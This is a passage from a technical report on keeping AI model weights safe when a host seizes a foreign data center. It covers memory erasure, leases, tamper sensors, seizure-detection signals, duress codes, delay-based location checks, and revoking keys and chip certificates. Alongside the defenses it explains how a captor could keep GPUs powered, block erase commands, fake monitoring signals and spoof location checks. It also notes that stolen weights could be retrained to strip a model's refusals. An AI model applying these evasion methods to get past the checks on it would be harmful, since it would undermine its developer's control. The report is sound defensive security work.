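A captor could then reach the memory directly only by exploiting a flaw in NVIDIA's firmware or by placing a probe inside the package. The GPU would have to stay on during probing, because HBM loses its contents without power. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a power limit of 1,100 watts for each GPU in a Blackwell test server, so the captor would have to cool a very hot chip while cutting into it. The captor would also need to succeed on every GPU that holds part of the model.

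Nobody is publicly known to have done this to a running data center GPU. But a state could buy the same GPU model and practice on it, and the seized machines might stay powered on for months. The CPU is the more likely target because researchers have already broken CPU enclaves with cheap equipment.

### Three ways the contents disappear

| | Trigger | Time needed | What a captor would do |
|---|---|---|---|
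| Power loss | A blackout, a switch, or someone unplugging the machine | Usually seconds, longer if the memory is cold | Keep the power on |
| Erasure by the enclave | The end of the lease | Well under a second if each GPU overwrites its own memory | Stop the program, or keep its commands from the GPU |
| Tamper response | An opened case or abnormal conditions | Almost instant for a key | Leave the case shut, or defeat the sensors |

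Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away once the power stops. Halderman and colleagues showed in 2008 that ordinary computer memory can stay readable for seconds after losing power, and for minutes if someone cools it. An attacker who restarts a machine quickly enough may therefore be able to read what the last program left in memory, a technique called a cold boot attack.

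HBM is harder to attack this way because a captor can't simply unplug it and read it in another computer, and would have to turn the same GPU back on. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes a lock that takes effect during a reset and blocks access to the GPU's memory until firmware has overwritten the old contents. The fading data left in CPU memory is encrypted, and its key is gone.

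### A worked example

Asad and Grunseid report that a B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. NVIDIA gives Rubin's memory a peak speed of 22 terabytes per second, 2.8 times Blackwell's, so Blackwell's peak is about 7.9 terabytes per second. At that speed, a B200 overwrites its whole memory in 183 ÷ 7,900 seconds, or about 23 milliseconds. A server with eight B200s takes no longer, because the GPUs work at the same time. Real overwriting runs below peak speed, but even at a quarter of that speed it takes less than a tenth of a second.

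Rubin is faster still, at about 13 milliseconds for 288 gigabytes.

The program has to make each GPU overwrite its own memory. If it sent zeros from the CPU instead, they would cross the encrypted link, which Asad and Grunseid measured at about 10 gigabytes per second. Erasing each GPU would then take about 18 seconds, roughly 800 times as long. The program should also make the GPU flush its cache afterwards, because the last zeros may still be in the cache, with old weights left in memory.

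If the loader left a full terabyte of weights in CPU memory, overwriting it at 200 gigabytes per second would take another five seconds. Overwriting the one-gigabyte buffer takes about five milliseconds.

### Why the erasure might never happen

Fast erasure doesn't help if the erase command never reaches the GPU. The lease check runs on the CPU, and its commands travel to the GPU over connections that the host controls, so the host can block them. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such blocking as denial of service, but here it would prevent the weights from being erased.

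Gu and colleagues studied how NVIDIA's driver scrubs GPU memory in confidential mode. The driver writes signed commands into memory that the host can see, and a security processor on the GPU checks the signatures before running the commands. The host can't alter the commands, but the signals that track their progress have no such protection. A developer's program should therefore read back samples of the memory over the encrypted channel before treating the weights as erased.

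A timer in the GPU's own firmware would be a better safeguard. If the GPU received no valid message from its enclave for, say, ten minutes, it would automatically erase its memory. This would work even if a captor paused the virtual machine to stop the lease check from running. A developer can't add such a timer because the GPU accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's published descriptions of the confidential mode don't mention one.

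### Why a careful captor keeps the power on

Cutting the power protects the weights better than any program can, but the captor decides whether to cut it. A captor that understands the system will leave the machines running, and data centers have batteries, generators and duplicate power lines to prevent outages.

The captor's best option is to keep a server powered and cooled with the approved program stopped. Even then, the server can crash and lose the weights from memory. If each server crashes at random about once a month, only about five of 100 would still hold their weights after three months. Paused servers do less work and would probably crash less often, so a developer should not count on losing that many.

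One remedy is a small controller inside the server, separate from the virtual machine, that could cut power to the GPUs unless it received a fresh signed renewal. Pausing the program would then no longer keep the weights in memory. The captor could still try to wire around the controller, so the controller would need an enclosure that reacts when someone opens it. The host would also have to accept a device in its servers that a foreign company can use to shut them down.

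### What key-storage modules do

Makers of hardware security modules have long built such enclosures. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys, defines four levels of physical security.

| Level | Main physical requirement | Nearest equivalent in an AI server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Any server |
| 2 | Visible signs of tampering, such as broken seals | Seals that the developer adds to the case |
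| 3 | Erases its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door | A case switch that triggers erasure, which server makers don't normally offer |
| 4 | Detects penetration from any direction and erases at once, and guards against abnormal voltage and temperature | None publicly known |

Many servers already have a switch that records when someone opens the case. It usually reports to the host's management system and erases nothing. A seal helps only if someone the developer trusts can inspect it later, which is unlikely after a seizure. No AI server is publicly known to offer Level 3 or Level 4 protection for the memory that holds the weights.

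A GPU rack is harder to protect against tampering than a key-storage module, partly because of its size. A key-storage module is often a single card that gives off little heat, so its maker can wrap the sensitive parts in a mesh of fine wires that detects drilling. A Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs, pipes for liquid cooling and switch trays that technicians can replace while the rack is running. A sealed envelope around the rack would need openings for coolant, power and cables, and its sensors would have to distinguish a routine tray replacement from an attack.

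For a single server, false alarms are easier to avoid. Technicians normally shut a server down before they open it to replace a GPU, and the shutdown already clears the weights from memory. The sensor only needs to erase the weights if the case opens while the power is on.

A key-storage module also has to erase only a few keys, while an AI server has to erase a terabyte or more of weights. Chip makers could reduce this difference by encrypting HBM with a key held in a small tamper-sensing circuit. The circuit could then make all the weights unreadable by erasing the key, a few dozen bytes, even if the main processor had stopped. Until someone sells such a chip, a tamper sensor in an AI server would have to cut the power to the GPUs or start an overwrite. Neither response protects against a captor that attacks through software or the network without opening the case.

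### The EP-3 incident

Without automatic erasure, people on site would have to destroy the weights themselves. Even a loyal military crew can fail badly at destroying sensitive material, as one well-documented case shows. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an EP-3E, a US Navy surveillance plane, over the South China Sea. The damaged plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people and a large amount of secret equipment and data aboard.

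The crew had well under an hour between the collision and the landing, on a plane that had nearly crashed. They threw some material into the sea, smashed equipment with an axe and other improvised tools, and tore up papers, and continued for some minutes on the runway. The US Navy and the National Security Agency reviewed the damage that July, and The Intercept published their report in 2017. Some papers, recordings and computer equipment survived, and the reviewers considered it highly probable that China had gained access to classified material. They particularly blamed poor preparation, since the crew had little training in emergency destruction.

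The plane's crew had to find and destroy many separate objects by hand. In a data center, one switch that cuts the power to a hall would remove every decrypted copy in it within seconds or minutes. The files on disk can stay because they are encrypted. Staff could practice with the switch during planned maintenance, and a captor could not use it to obtain a key.

But the EP-3's crew worked for the country whose secrets they were destroying. At a hosted site, most staff work for the host, and soldiers may be in the room before anyone reaches the switch. An employee who used it would still be in the building and might be punished for destroying what the soldiers came to take. A developer can reasonably give its own staff such a switch to use during an early evacuation, but it shouldn't ask them to stay behind to use it.

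## Telling a takeover from an ordinary outage

When a hosted site goes offline, a broken cable is a far more likely cause than a seizure. A host that seizes the site can also keep it online so that it appears to work normally. The developer has to judge from abroad whether the site has been seized, using signals that the host partly controls, and decide how strongly to react before it can be sure.

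### What a captor can silence or fake

A captor can block nearly every signal sent from inside the building. Faking a normal reading is harder, and some signals look normal only if the captor keeps the site running normally.

| Signal | Can a captor silence it? | Can a captor fake a normal reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave heartbeats | Yes, by cutting the link | Only by keeping the approved program running, or with an extracted attestation key |
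| Second cable or satellite link | Yes, by unplugging or jamming it | Only by keeping the link working |
| Power and cooling readings | Yes | Yes, if they come from the host's sensors |
| Door and camera feeds | Yes | Yes, with old recordings |
| Restart patterns | Yes, by cutting the link | Only by keeping the servers running without unusual restarts |
| Staff check-ins | Yes, by detaining the staff | Only with the staff's help or their codes |
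| Public routing data | No, but a national blackout can hide the cause | Only by keeping the site's network reachable |
| News and diplomatic warnings | Not abroad | Partly, by denying the reports |

A captor that hasn't extracted an attestation key can produce valid heartbeats only by running the approved program, so it remains subject to the developer's leases and quotas. But a site under a secret legal order would also keep sending valid heartbeats.

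Independent network paths help rule out ordinary faults. If a site has cables from two companies and a satellite terminal, a failed router usually disables only one connection, so the loss of all three within a minute deserves attention. The developer should check that the cables follow separate routes, because two companies may lease fibers in the same trench.

Power and cooling readings usually come from the host's own equipment, so the host can falsify them. Monfared and colleagues warn that someone with full control of a server can also reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. They propose that the developer instead send the GPU a large matrix multiplication with random inputs, then check the answer and how long it took. To pass, the host has to keep a suitable GPU running, though it could be a different GPU from the one the developer meant to test.

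A captor can replace a live camera feed with old footage. A screen in the camera's view that shows a fresh random number would expose a simple recording, but software can paste the new number into old video. Door sensors are even easier to fake. These feeds are most useful against a captor that is in a hurry and forgets about them.

Restarts are more informative because the key service records every request for a key. If 100 servers each restart about once a month, independently and at random, three or more will restart in the same hour three or four times a year, and five or more about once in 300 years. In practice, a power dip or a software update can restart many servers at once, so the host should announce maintenance in advance.

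Public routing data shows whether the rest of the internet can still reach the site's network. Networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and independent monitors record those announcements. If only one data center's addresses disappear from the records, the cause is probably local, but the loss of a whole country's addresses could be due to anything from a cable break to a government order. In Sudan, outside monitors could tell when the shutdown happened but not who had ordered it.

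News reports and diplomatic warnings are the hardest signals for a captor to control, and they can arrive before the seizure. Iran, for example, publicly threatened Stargate UAE. A secret legal order may produce no such warning.

### Check-ins and duress codes

Staff can report things that no sensor measures, such as a ministry's order or armed men at the gate. A developer with people on site can ask them to check in at fixed times with a short code. A second code, called a duress code, looks equally valid to anyone watching but signals to the developer that the sender is under threat. The system must reply to both codes in the same way.

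A captor can demand the safe code but cannot test which code it received. It can defeat the system by learning the codes beforehand, perhaps from a bribed employee or a compromised phone.

The developer's reaction could also expose whoever sent the duress code. If key releases stop a minute after an engineer types a code, the captor can guess why. The developer can disguise its reaction by also pausing releases at random times during normal operation. Using a duress code should be optional, and staff who find it too dangerous can send the normal code.

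Typing errors can make a single duress code weak evidence of a takeover. If four people at each site check in three times a day, each site sends 4,380 codes a year. If they send a duress code by mistake once in 10,000 check-ins, a developer with a thousand sites gets about 438 false alarms a year. If hosts seize one of those sites that year, a single duress code has only about a 0.2% chance of signaling a real seizure. If the duress codes are different enough from the normal ones that mistakes happen once in a million check-ins, the chance rises to about 19%. Duress codes from two people within an hour would be much stronger evidence.

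### Measuring distance by signal delay

Delay-based location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a machine can be. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the machine a random number and times the signed reply. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometers of distance:

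distance in kilometers ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after three milliseconds puts the machine within 300 kilometers of the landmark, assuming the signal travels through fiber. The machine is probably much closer, because real cables take detours and routers add delay. The host can delay a reply to make the machine seem farther away, but can't make a distant machine answer faster than the signal can travel. A cautious verifier would allow 150 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time, since radio signals in air travel about one and a half times as fast as light in fiber.

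The verifier can narrow the area by using several landmarks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes drawing a circle around each landmark, with a radius set by the delay. The machine must be where all the circles overlap, so the verifier can reject any claimed location outside that area without trusting the cloud provider's region name.

The time the chip spends signing also counts as distance, so a signature that takes ten milliseconds adds 1,000 kilometers to the radius. The approved program can avoid this by first passing a full attestation and agreeing on a secret with the landmark. It then answers the timed question in microseconds, using a short calculation based on that secret.

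*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a network of landmarks in or near major data center hubs. Chip makers would add the necessary functions through a firmware update. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, could periodically request a check.

The best place for a landmark depends on the threat. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip can measure its location precisely. But a host can seize a landmark in its own country, so one across the border is safer, though less precise. If a signal takes five milliseconds to travel from the landmark to the site and back, the server could be anywhere within 500 kilometers of the landmark. Moving the server to a laboratory 50 kilometers away would change the fiber delay by about half a millisecond if the cable ran straight,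 and ordinary network traffic could hide a change that small.

An extracted attestation key defeats the check. The host could leave a small computer at the old site to answer on time with that key while the real chip sits in a laboratory.

Even with an uncompromised key, the location check can detect that a server has moved but not that someone else has taken control of the data center. If soldiers replace the guards and leave the servers in their racks, every signal travels the same distance as before. Moving an ordinary server also requires switching it off, which clears the decrypted weights from memory. The check is therefore most useful when a server restarts and requests the weight key.

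### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA's location software is part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official expected it to be about as precise as other internet-based services, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. When NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025, installing it was optional.

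NVIDIA made the service generally available in May 2026. A program on each server reports power use, temperature and faults, and the service checks the GPUs' integrity daily or on demand. NVIDIA describes the program as read-only, so it can report a problem with a GPU but not stop the GPU.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the service at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the service already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and NVIDIA will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

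A developer can't rely on this service to detect a seizure. The data center label comes from the program on the operator's server, and customers can edit the coordinates attached to it, according to NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging*. The developer should treat both as claims by the host and trust only a measured delay. The host can also block the program's connection with its firewall. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* lists firewall rules among the checks for when the program can't connect.

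According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the service's attestation works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not in confidential-computing mode. The developer of an enclave-protected model would therefore have to use its own attestation and landmarks.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The committee's version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and it lets the commerce secretary waive some rules that could harm US competitiveness.

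Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that facility inspections, company attestations or location signals could all satisfy the draft. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement them. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, but its announcement later that month suggests at least a basic version is practical.

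Eastland reported that the Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December. The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so a developer can't count on it before late 2027. It also allows periodic inspections but doesn't require surprise visits. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, makes the sound objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

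Congress and NVIDIA are trying to stop smugglers from taking chips to countries such as China, but a seized site in an approved country would pass their checks.

### The odds that an outage is a seizure

Suppose each site has 12 ordinary outages a year, and hosts seize one site in a thousand each year, cutting the link each time. The seizure rate is a guess, because no seizure of an AI data center is publicly known. A thousand sites would then have 12,000 ordinary outages and one outage caused by a seizure each year. The chance that any given outage is a seizure is therefore 1 in 12,001, or about 0.008%.

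Further signals can change this probability a great deal. Suppose the satellite link fails in the same minute as the cables, and the staff miss their next check-in. If both happen in half of all seizures but in only one of every 2,000 ordinary outages, they are a thousand times more likely in a seizure. Six of the 12,000 ordinary outages would show both signals, as would an average of 0.5 seizures. The chance that an outage with both signals is a seizure is then 0.5 ÷ 6.5, or about 8%.

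So even with evidence this strong, about 12 alarms in 13 are false. The developer also can't treat each missing signal as separate evidence, because a storm can bring down the cables, the power and the phone network together, and staff without a phone can't check in.

The length of an outage is also evidence of whether a site has been seized. The table assumes that a seized site stays offline and that the lengths of ordinary outages average 30 minutes and follow the exponential distribution used for the leases.

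| Time since the link failed | Ordinary outages that last this long | Chance of a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.008% |
| 1 hour | 13.5% | 0.06% |
| 2 hours | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 hours | 0.03% | 20% |

The last row overstates the chance of a seizure at most real sites. If one ordinary outage in a hundred is a cable break that takes days to repair, the chance that an outage still going after four hours is a seizure falls from 20% to about 0.8%. Long outages are rare, so a developer may have only a few past cases from which to estimate their frequency.

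These odds favor automatic expiry for machines already running. In the first hours after contact is lost, a person would have almost no basis for declaring a seizure, and an order to erase the weights couldn't reach the machines anyway. A lease expires without anyone having to estimate the likelihood of a seizure or send a message, but it will occasionally shut machines down when there was no seizure.

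People are more useful when the link returns, because the servers then request keys with valid attestations no matter who controls the building. With 12 outages a year, the developer would have to call a known contact about once a month to confirm that nothing has changed. That is reasonable for a site with a dangerous model, although the call can't rule out a secret order or a threat to the person who answers.

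### How war changes the odds

War makes both seizures and outages more common. Suppose seizures become 50 times as frequent, or one per 20 site-years, and outages become ten times as frequent, or 120 a year at each site. About 0.04% of outages with no other sign of a takeover would then be seizures, only five times the peacetime share. If both rates rose by the same factor, the share would not change.

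Other signals become less useful because ordinary wartime outages produce them too. Suppose the lost satellite link and missed check-in together accompany one ordinary outage in 20, up from one in 2,000 in peacetime. They are then only ten times as likely in a seizure as in an ordinary outage. When both occur, the chance of a seizure is about 0.4%, compared with 8% in peacetime, even though a seizure in any given year is 50 times as likely.

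In wartime, a developer that waits for a suspicious outage before acting may act too late. It should treat the war itself as a reason to shorten leases or withdraw its most capable models while it still can.

A host that plans a seizure can also weaken the signals in peacetime by causing short, harmless outages over several months, until the developer's staff stop investigating them. Each outage lets the host see how the developer reacts.

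### A graded response

The evidence may stay weak for hours or days, so the developer should respond in steps, starting with measures that are easy to reverse.

| Step | When to take it | Effect on a captor | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold new releases | The whole site goes silent, or staff miss a check-in | Servers that restart can't load the model | About three servers in 100 drop out each day |
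| Shorten leases | Fighting or threats nearby, or odd restarts while the link works | A later cut leaves less time with the model | Ordinary faults stop the model more often |
| Stop renewals | Several independent warning signs, or duress codes from two people | Approved programs erase the weights when their leases end | Every user at the site loses the model |
| Revoke the site's access | A confirmed seizure | The site can't regain access with its old credentials | The developer has to set up the site again |

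The developer can automate a hold on key releases because a false alarm does little harm at first. Running servers keep working, and the developer can lift the hold after a call. The hold works only with a developer-side key service, because it can't reach a broker inside the facility once the link is cut.

Shorter leases work only if the developer introduces them before the link fails. At the outage rates assumed earlier, reducing a four-hour lease to one hour for a week adds roughly a 3 to 4% chance of a false shutdown. If the host blocks the shorter lease, the enclave gets no renewal and its old lease expires within four hours.

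To decide whether to stop renewals, the developer has to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose stopping a healthy site costs $1 million, while failing to stop a seized one costs $1 billion. If p is the probability of a seizure, the expected costs are equal when p × $1 billion = (1 − p) × $1 million, so p is about 0.1%. On those figures, the developer should stop renewals at 8%, and even at the wartime 0.4%, but not at 0.008%. These dollar amounts are invented, and each developer has to choose its own. If a hospital depends on the model, a false alarm could kill patients, so the developer should require stronger evidence or arrange a substitute in advance.

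The harm from an undetected seizure grows each day, because a captor that still receives renewals can keep collecting the model's answers and attacking the chips.

The enclaves keep renewing their leases while staff decide whether to intervene, even if the meeting takes two hours, so one person on duty outside the host country should be able to stop renewals alone. Resuming renewals should require two people, because a captor may pressure or deceive one person.

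Revocation can usually wait until the developer has confirmed a takeover. Once the developer has stopped releases and renewals, revoking the site's keys adds little protection in the first hours, and a mistaken revocation could take days or weeks to undo.

An enemy of the host could also exploit a response that is too sensitive, for example by cutting cables to make the developer shut down a service the country needs. A host that repeatedly loses service to false alarms will probably demand weaker protection, such as longer leases or a local key broker.

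## Revoking access and knowing what it reaches

Once a developer concludes that a host has seized its data center, it can withdraw access in eight ways. The developer controls the first five itself and can start all of them from its home country within minutes. None of the eight can retrieve weights the host has already copied or answers the model has already given.

### Eight measures, in order

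The table assumes a developer-side key service, separate keys A and B for each site, leases, and a gateway abroad that signs every request. The last five columns give the effect on each thing the captor may hold.

| Measure | Who controls it | How fast | Needs a link to the site? | Ciphertext on disk | Keys held locally | Running enclaves | Plaintext already copied | Outputs already collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
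| 1. Stop key releases | Developer | Seconds | No | Stays unreadable | None | None until they restart | None | None |
| 2. Stop lease renewals | Developer | When the leases end | No | None | Approved program erases A | Approved program erases the weights | None | None |
| 3. Destroy the site's B and the developer's copies of its A | Developer | Minutes, or days for backups | No | Stays unreadable even if someone later breaks into the key service | None | None | None | None |
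| 4. Remove the site's chips and image from the approved lists | Developer | Seconds | No | Blocks requests from those chips through any site | None | Blocks the next renewal | None | None |
| 5. Withdraw gateway credentials | Developer | About two minutes | No | None | None | Answers stop | None | None |
| 6. Revoke the chips' certificates | Chip maker | Days or longer | Only for a verifier at the site | Blocks requests to up-to-date verifiers | A local broker refuses the chips, if it gets the news | Blocks the next renewal | None | None |
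| 7. Stop updates and support | Developer and suppliers | Months | No | None | None | Fewer each month as parts fail | None | None |
| 8. Use contracts, sanctions and export controls | Courts and governments | Weeks to years | No | None | None | Harder to replace parts | May deter use or sale | May deter use or sale |

Stopping releases comes first because it is immediate and easy to reverse, but the developer may not be able to do it alone. If the developer split B among three custodians and any two can release the key, the in-facility broker and the company in the third country can still release it together. The developer then has to reach that company at once, so the contract should name someone there who answers at any hour.

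Renewals can be easier to stop than releases. If the enclaves require signatures from two renewal servers, switching off either one is enough.

If the link is still up, as it might be after a secret legal order, the developer should withdraw the gateway credentials when it stops renewing leases. Otherwise, the captor could keep collecting answers for whatever remains of a four-hour lease. If the link is down, this step can wait because the captor can't reach the gateway.

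The site's machines and staff usually hold other credentials, such as passwords for the image registry, the monitoring system and the developer's internal network. A captor with an engineer's laptop could use these credentials to attack the developer's systems in its home country. The developer should keep a list of every credential at each site. When it cancels the passwords, it should also end open login sessions, which can stay valid after a password changes.

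### Destroying the wrapping key

After the first measure, the key service refuses the site's requests but still holds B. Someone who later bribes an administrator or breaks into the service could unwrap the site's copy of A. Destroying B prevents this, provided the developer destroys every copy of B and of that site's A.

Backups are the main difficulty. A key service normally keeps several, because losing B by accident would stop the site. Some cloud providers also delay deletion to protect customers from mistakes. AWS's key service, for example, disables the key at once but waits at least seven days before deleting it. Someone with enough authority could cancel the deletion before then.

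If the developer destroys B by mistake, it loses time but not the model, because it still has the original weights. It would have to encrypt them under new keys and send the file again. Sending one terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit line and a little over two hours over a 1-gigabit line. Checking and enrolling the machines again would probably take far longer.

The developer should keep the key service's records when it destroys the keys, because it will need the records to assess the damage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption so that the developer can trace illicit ones.

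### Why old enclave images must lose access

An image that was safe when the developer approved it can become dangerous if someone later discovers a bug in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that bugs may be in the code that reads weights and requests, the network clients, the Linux kernel, and libraries such as PyTorch. Much of this software is open source, and its maintainers usually announce a flaw when they fix it.

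Suppose the developer retired build 38 in June, and in December the maintainers of one of its libraries announce a serious flaw. If build 38 is still on the approved list, a host that kept the old file can start it again, pass attestation and use the flaw to read A.

At a seized site, a closed developer-side key service refuses every image, including the old build 38. But if the site has a sealed key or an in-facility broker, the captor can still start build 38 for as long as the hardware works, and can wait until someone publishes a usable flaw.

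The developer's other sites are also at risk. The captor has a copy of the current image and can search it for unpublished flaws. A flaw it finds would also work at any other site running the same build, if the captor can get a cooperative or hacked host to use it there. After a seizure, the developer should prepare a new build, move the other sites to it, and then remove the old one from every list.

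Two mistakes can leave a retired image approved. If the developer restores its key service from last month's backup, it also restores last month's approved list, which may include images retired since then. The developer can block those images by keeping a separate list of retired hashes and checking every request against it. People also forget to remove images from the approved list. If each approval expires after 60 days unless two people renew it, a forgotten image drops off the list.

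The developer should also stop sending corrected images to a site it suspects. A captor can compare the corrected version with the old one, work out what the developer fixed, and then attack the old version.

### Revoking certificates at Intel, AMD and NVIDIA

A chip maker can revoke the certificate that authenticates a chip's attestation key. Verifiers that receive notice of the revocation then reject every attestation the key signs, including forged ones. The three makers handle revocation very differently.

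| | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a verifier finds out | It downloads a list of revoked certificates | It downloads a list for each processor family | It asks an online service about each certificate |
| Can the maker single out one chip? | Yes | Not with the current certificates | Yes |
| Publicly known case | November 2025, after TEE.fail | None | None |

Intel provides the only well-documented case. To demonstrate TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel's announcement on the attack is dated October 28, 2025. Twelve days later, on November 9, Intel updated its revocation lists and told everyone who runs a verifier to download them again.

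The update did not reach every verifier. Intel warned that the sample verification tool the researchers had supplied with the bot would keep accepting the fake attestations because it used an older stored copy of the list. A broker at a seized site would make the same error if the captor blocked new lists from reaching it.

Revocation also makes it harder for a captor to give an Intel machine a new identity, because Intel's registration service for multiprocessor servers accepts only a "genuine, non-revoked" platform.

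A standard revocation list can't single out one AMD chip. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), every chip's certificate has the serial number zero. Revocation lists identify certificates by issuer and serial number, so an entry for number zero would match every chip whose certificate comes from the same issuer. AMD could instead revoke the intermediate certificate used to verify a whole processor family, but this would make honest customers' machines around the world fail attestation.

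AMD doesn't seem to intend its revocation list for individual chips. The documentation of *go-sev-guest*, an open-source library that checks AMD attestations, describes the list as empty at the time of writing. The library's developers had talked to AMD and expected the list never to contain a chip's certificate. The library doesn't check the list by default.

AMD creates each certificate on request, so it could in principle refuse to issue more for a seized chip. But certificates the host had already downloaded would remain valid, and they last seven years. A sample in IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* runs from April 2025 to April 2032.

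If BadFuse has exposed a chip's root seed, new firmware doesn't help, because an attacker can derive the key for every firmware version from that seed. So for AMD chips, the developer has to rely on its own list of enrolled chips.

NVIDIA's certificate service can report whether a single GPU's certificate has been revoked, and the sample response in NVIDIA's documentation is valid for one day. An honest verifier that stores such a response would detect a revocation within 24 hours, but a verifier that ignores the expiry date, or whose clock the captor has set back, might never detect it.

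A certificate can also be on hold, which in the usual certificate standard is a suspension that the issuer can lift. A hold would suit a suspected seizure because NVIDIA could reverse it after a false alarm. NVIDIA's description of its attestation results mentions a warning for a certificate on hold but doesn't specify whether the overall check fails. The developer's own policy should reject any certificate whose status is on hold, revoked or unknown.

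NVIDIA may have another way to act against a seized site. It announced that its attestation services would require API keys, which are access codes tied to a customer's account, from August 15, 2025. If NVIDIA canceled a local verifier's API key, the verifier could no longer get fresh data and would have to fail closed once its stored copies expired. A host with a second account could get around this.

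An air-gapped verifier can detect a revocation only if someone has loaded a revocation list that includes it. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* has the customer load AMD's list into the key manager in advance, but nobody would update that list after a seizure.

### Whether a chip maker would act for a developer

No chip maker is publicly known to have revoked a chip's certificate at a customer's request. Intel acted after researchers published a working attack, and its notice mentions no customer request.

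Intel accepts reports from anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine attestation key, and NVIDIA's certificate documentation includes a page for reporting a compromise. A seizure is a harder case because the developer may have no evidence that anyone has extracted a key. The chips are also genuine, often belong to the host, and may be running other customers' work.

Intel's older attestation system had one revocation list for private keys that someone had given to Intel and another for signatures from keys that Intel only suspected were compromised. Common standards are unlikely to settle how to handle such suspicions any time soon. A draft specification on device identity from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data center hardware, doesn't cover certificate revocation.

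A developer should therefore negotiate with the chip maker before it deploys. They could agree on a list of serial numbers, who may request a hold, what evidence that person must give, and how many hours the maker has to respond. The maker will want protection from lawsuits by the host, and a large developer is more likely than a small one to get this agreement.

Revocation by the chip maker adds little protection for the developer, whose own key service can remove the chips from its list in seconds. It mainly protects others, such as a second developer whose key service accepts any genuine chip, or users who check an enclave's attestation before sending it private data.

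### Stopping support and using the law

The last two measures work slowly. At the 5% failure rate assumed earlier, a captor that can't get spares loses about 40 of a site's 800 GPUs in the first year. It can combine working parts from broken servers, so it would still have about 95 working servers. Cutting off software support matters even less, because a captor that wants to keep a model running has little reason to install updates.

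Only contracts, sanctions and export controls can limit the use of copied weights or collected outputs, and they do so by pressuring the people who hold them. A court can order a company not to use or sell a stolen model, and a government can sanction a cloud provider that offers it. These threats matter to companies that do business abroad, but much less to an intelligence service that uses the model in secret.

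A contract can also discourage seizure of the site. The operator could post a large deposit in a third country, or agree to arbitration there, so that the developer has something to claim. The aircraft leasing companies that recovered money after 2022 did so through insurers and settlements. A developer should check whether its insurance covers the seizure of a data center and the loss of a trade secret, since many policies exclude war.

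### What revocation cannot undo

A captor that holds only ciphertext can keep it indefinitely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it could become readable through a later breach of the key service, an advance in codebreaking, much more computing power, or a quantum computer.

Guessing the key isn't realistic. Key A has 256 bits, so it has about 10^77 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^51 years on average to find the right one. The best known quantum method would still need about 2^128 steps, far beyond any foreseeable machine.

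The messages that delivered the key are a weaker point. During each release, the key service encrypts A to the enclave's public key, and both the public key and the encrypted copy of A pass through the host's network. If the exchange uses RSA or elliptic curves, a large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. A host that had recorded the exchange could then recover A and decrypt the weights. Destroying B wouldn't prevent this, because the recording contains everything the host needs to recover A.

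The developer can close this gap before deployment by using a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers, such as ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024. ML-KEM's public keys are much longer, but they still work with the release procedure because the attestation contains only a hash of the key.

It can't fix the connection between the CPU and GPU in the same way, because NVIDIA's driver and firmware set up the Diffie-Hellman exchange that protects it. If that exchange is an ordinary kind, a host that recorded the encrypted weights on their way to the GPU could decrypt them with the same quantum computer.

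No such computer exists yet, and a model that leads the field today may be far behind freely available ones in ten years. The developer should worry more about a leak of A within the next year or two, while the model still gives its holder an advantage.

Once a captor has read the unencrypted weights, revoking the developer's keys no longer protects them. The captor can copy the weights onto a few disks, retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it anywhere. Revocation also can't recall outputs the captor has already collected. If the captor has trained a new model on those outputs, deleting the original text would not affect that model.

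### When to treat the weights as stolen

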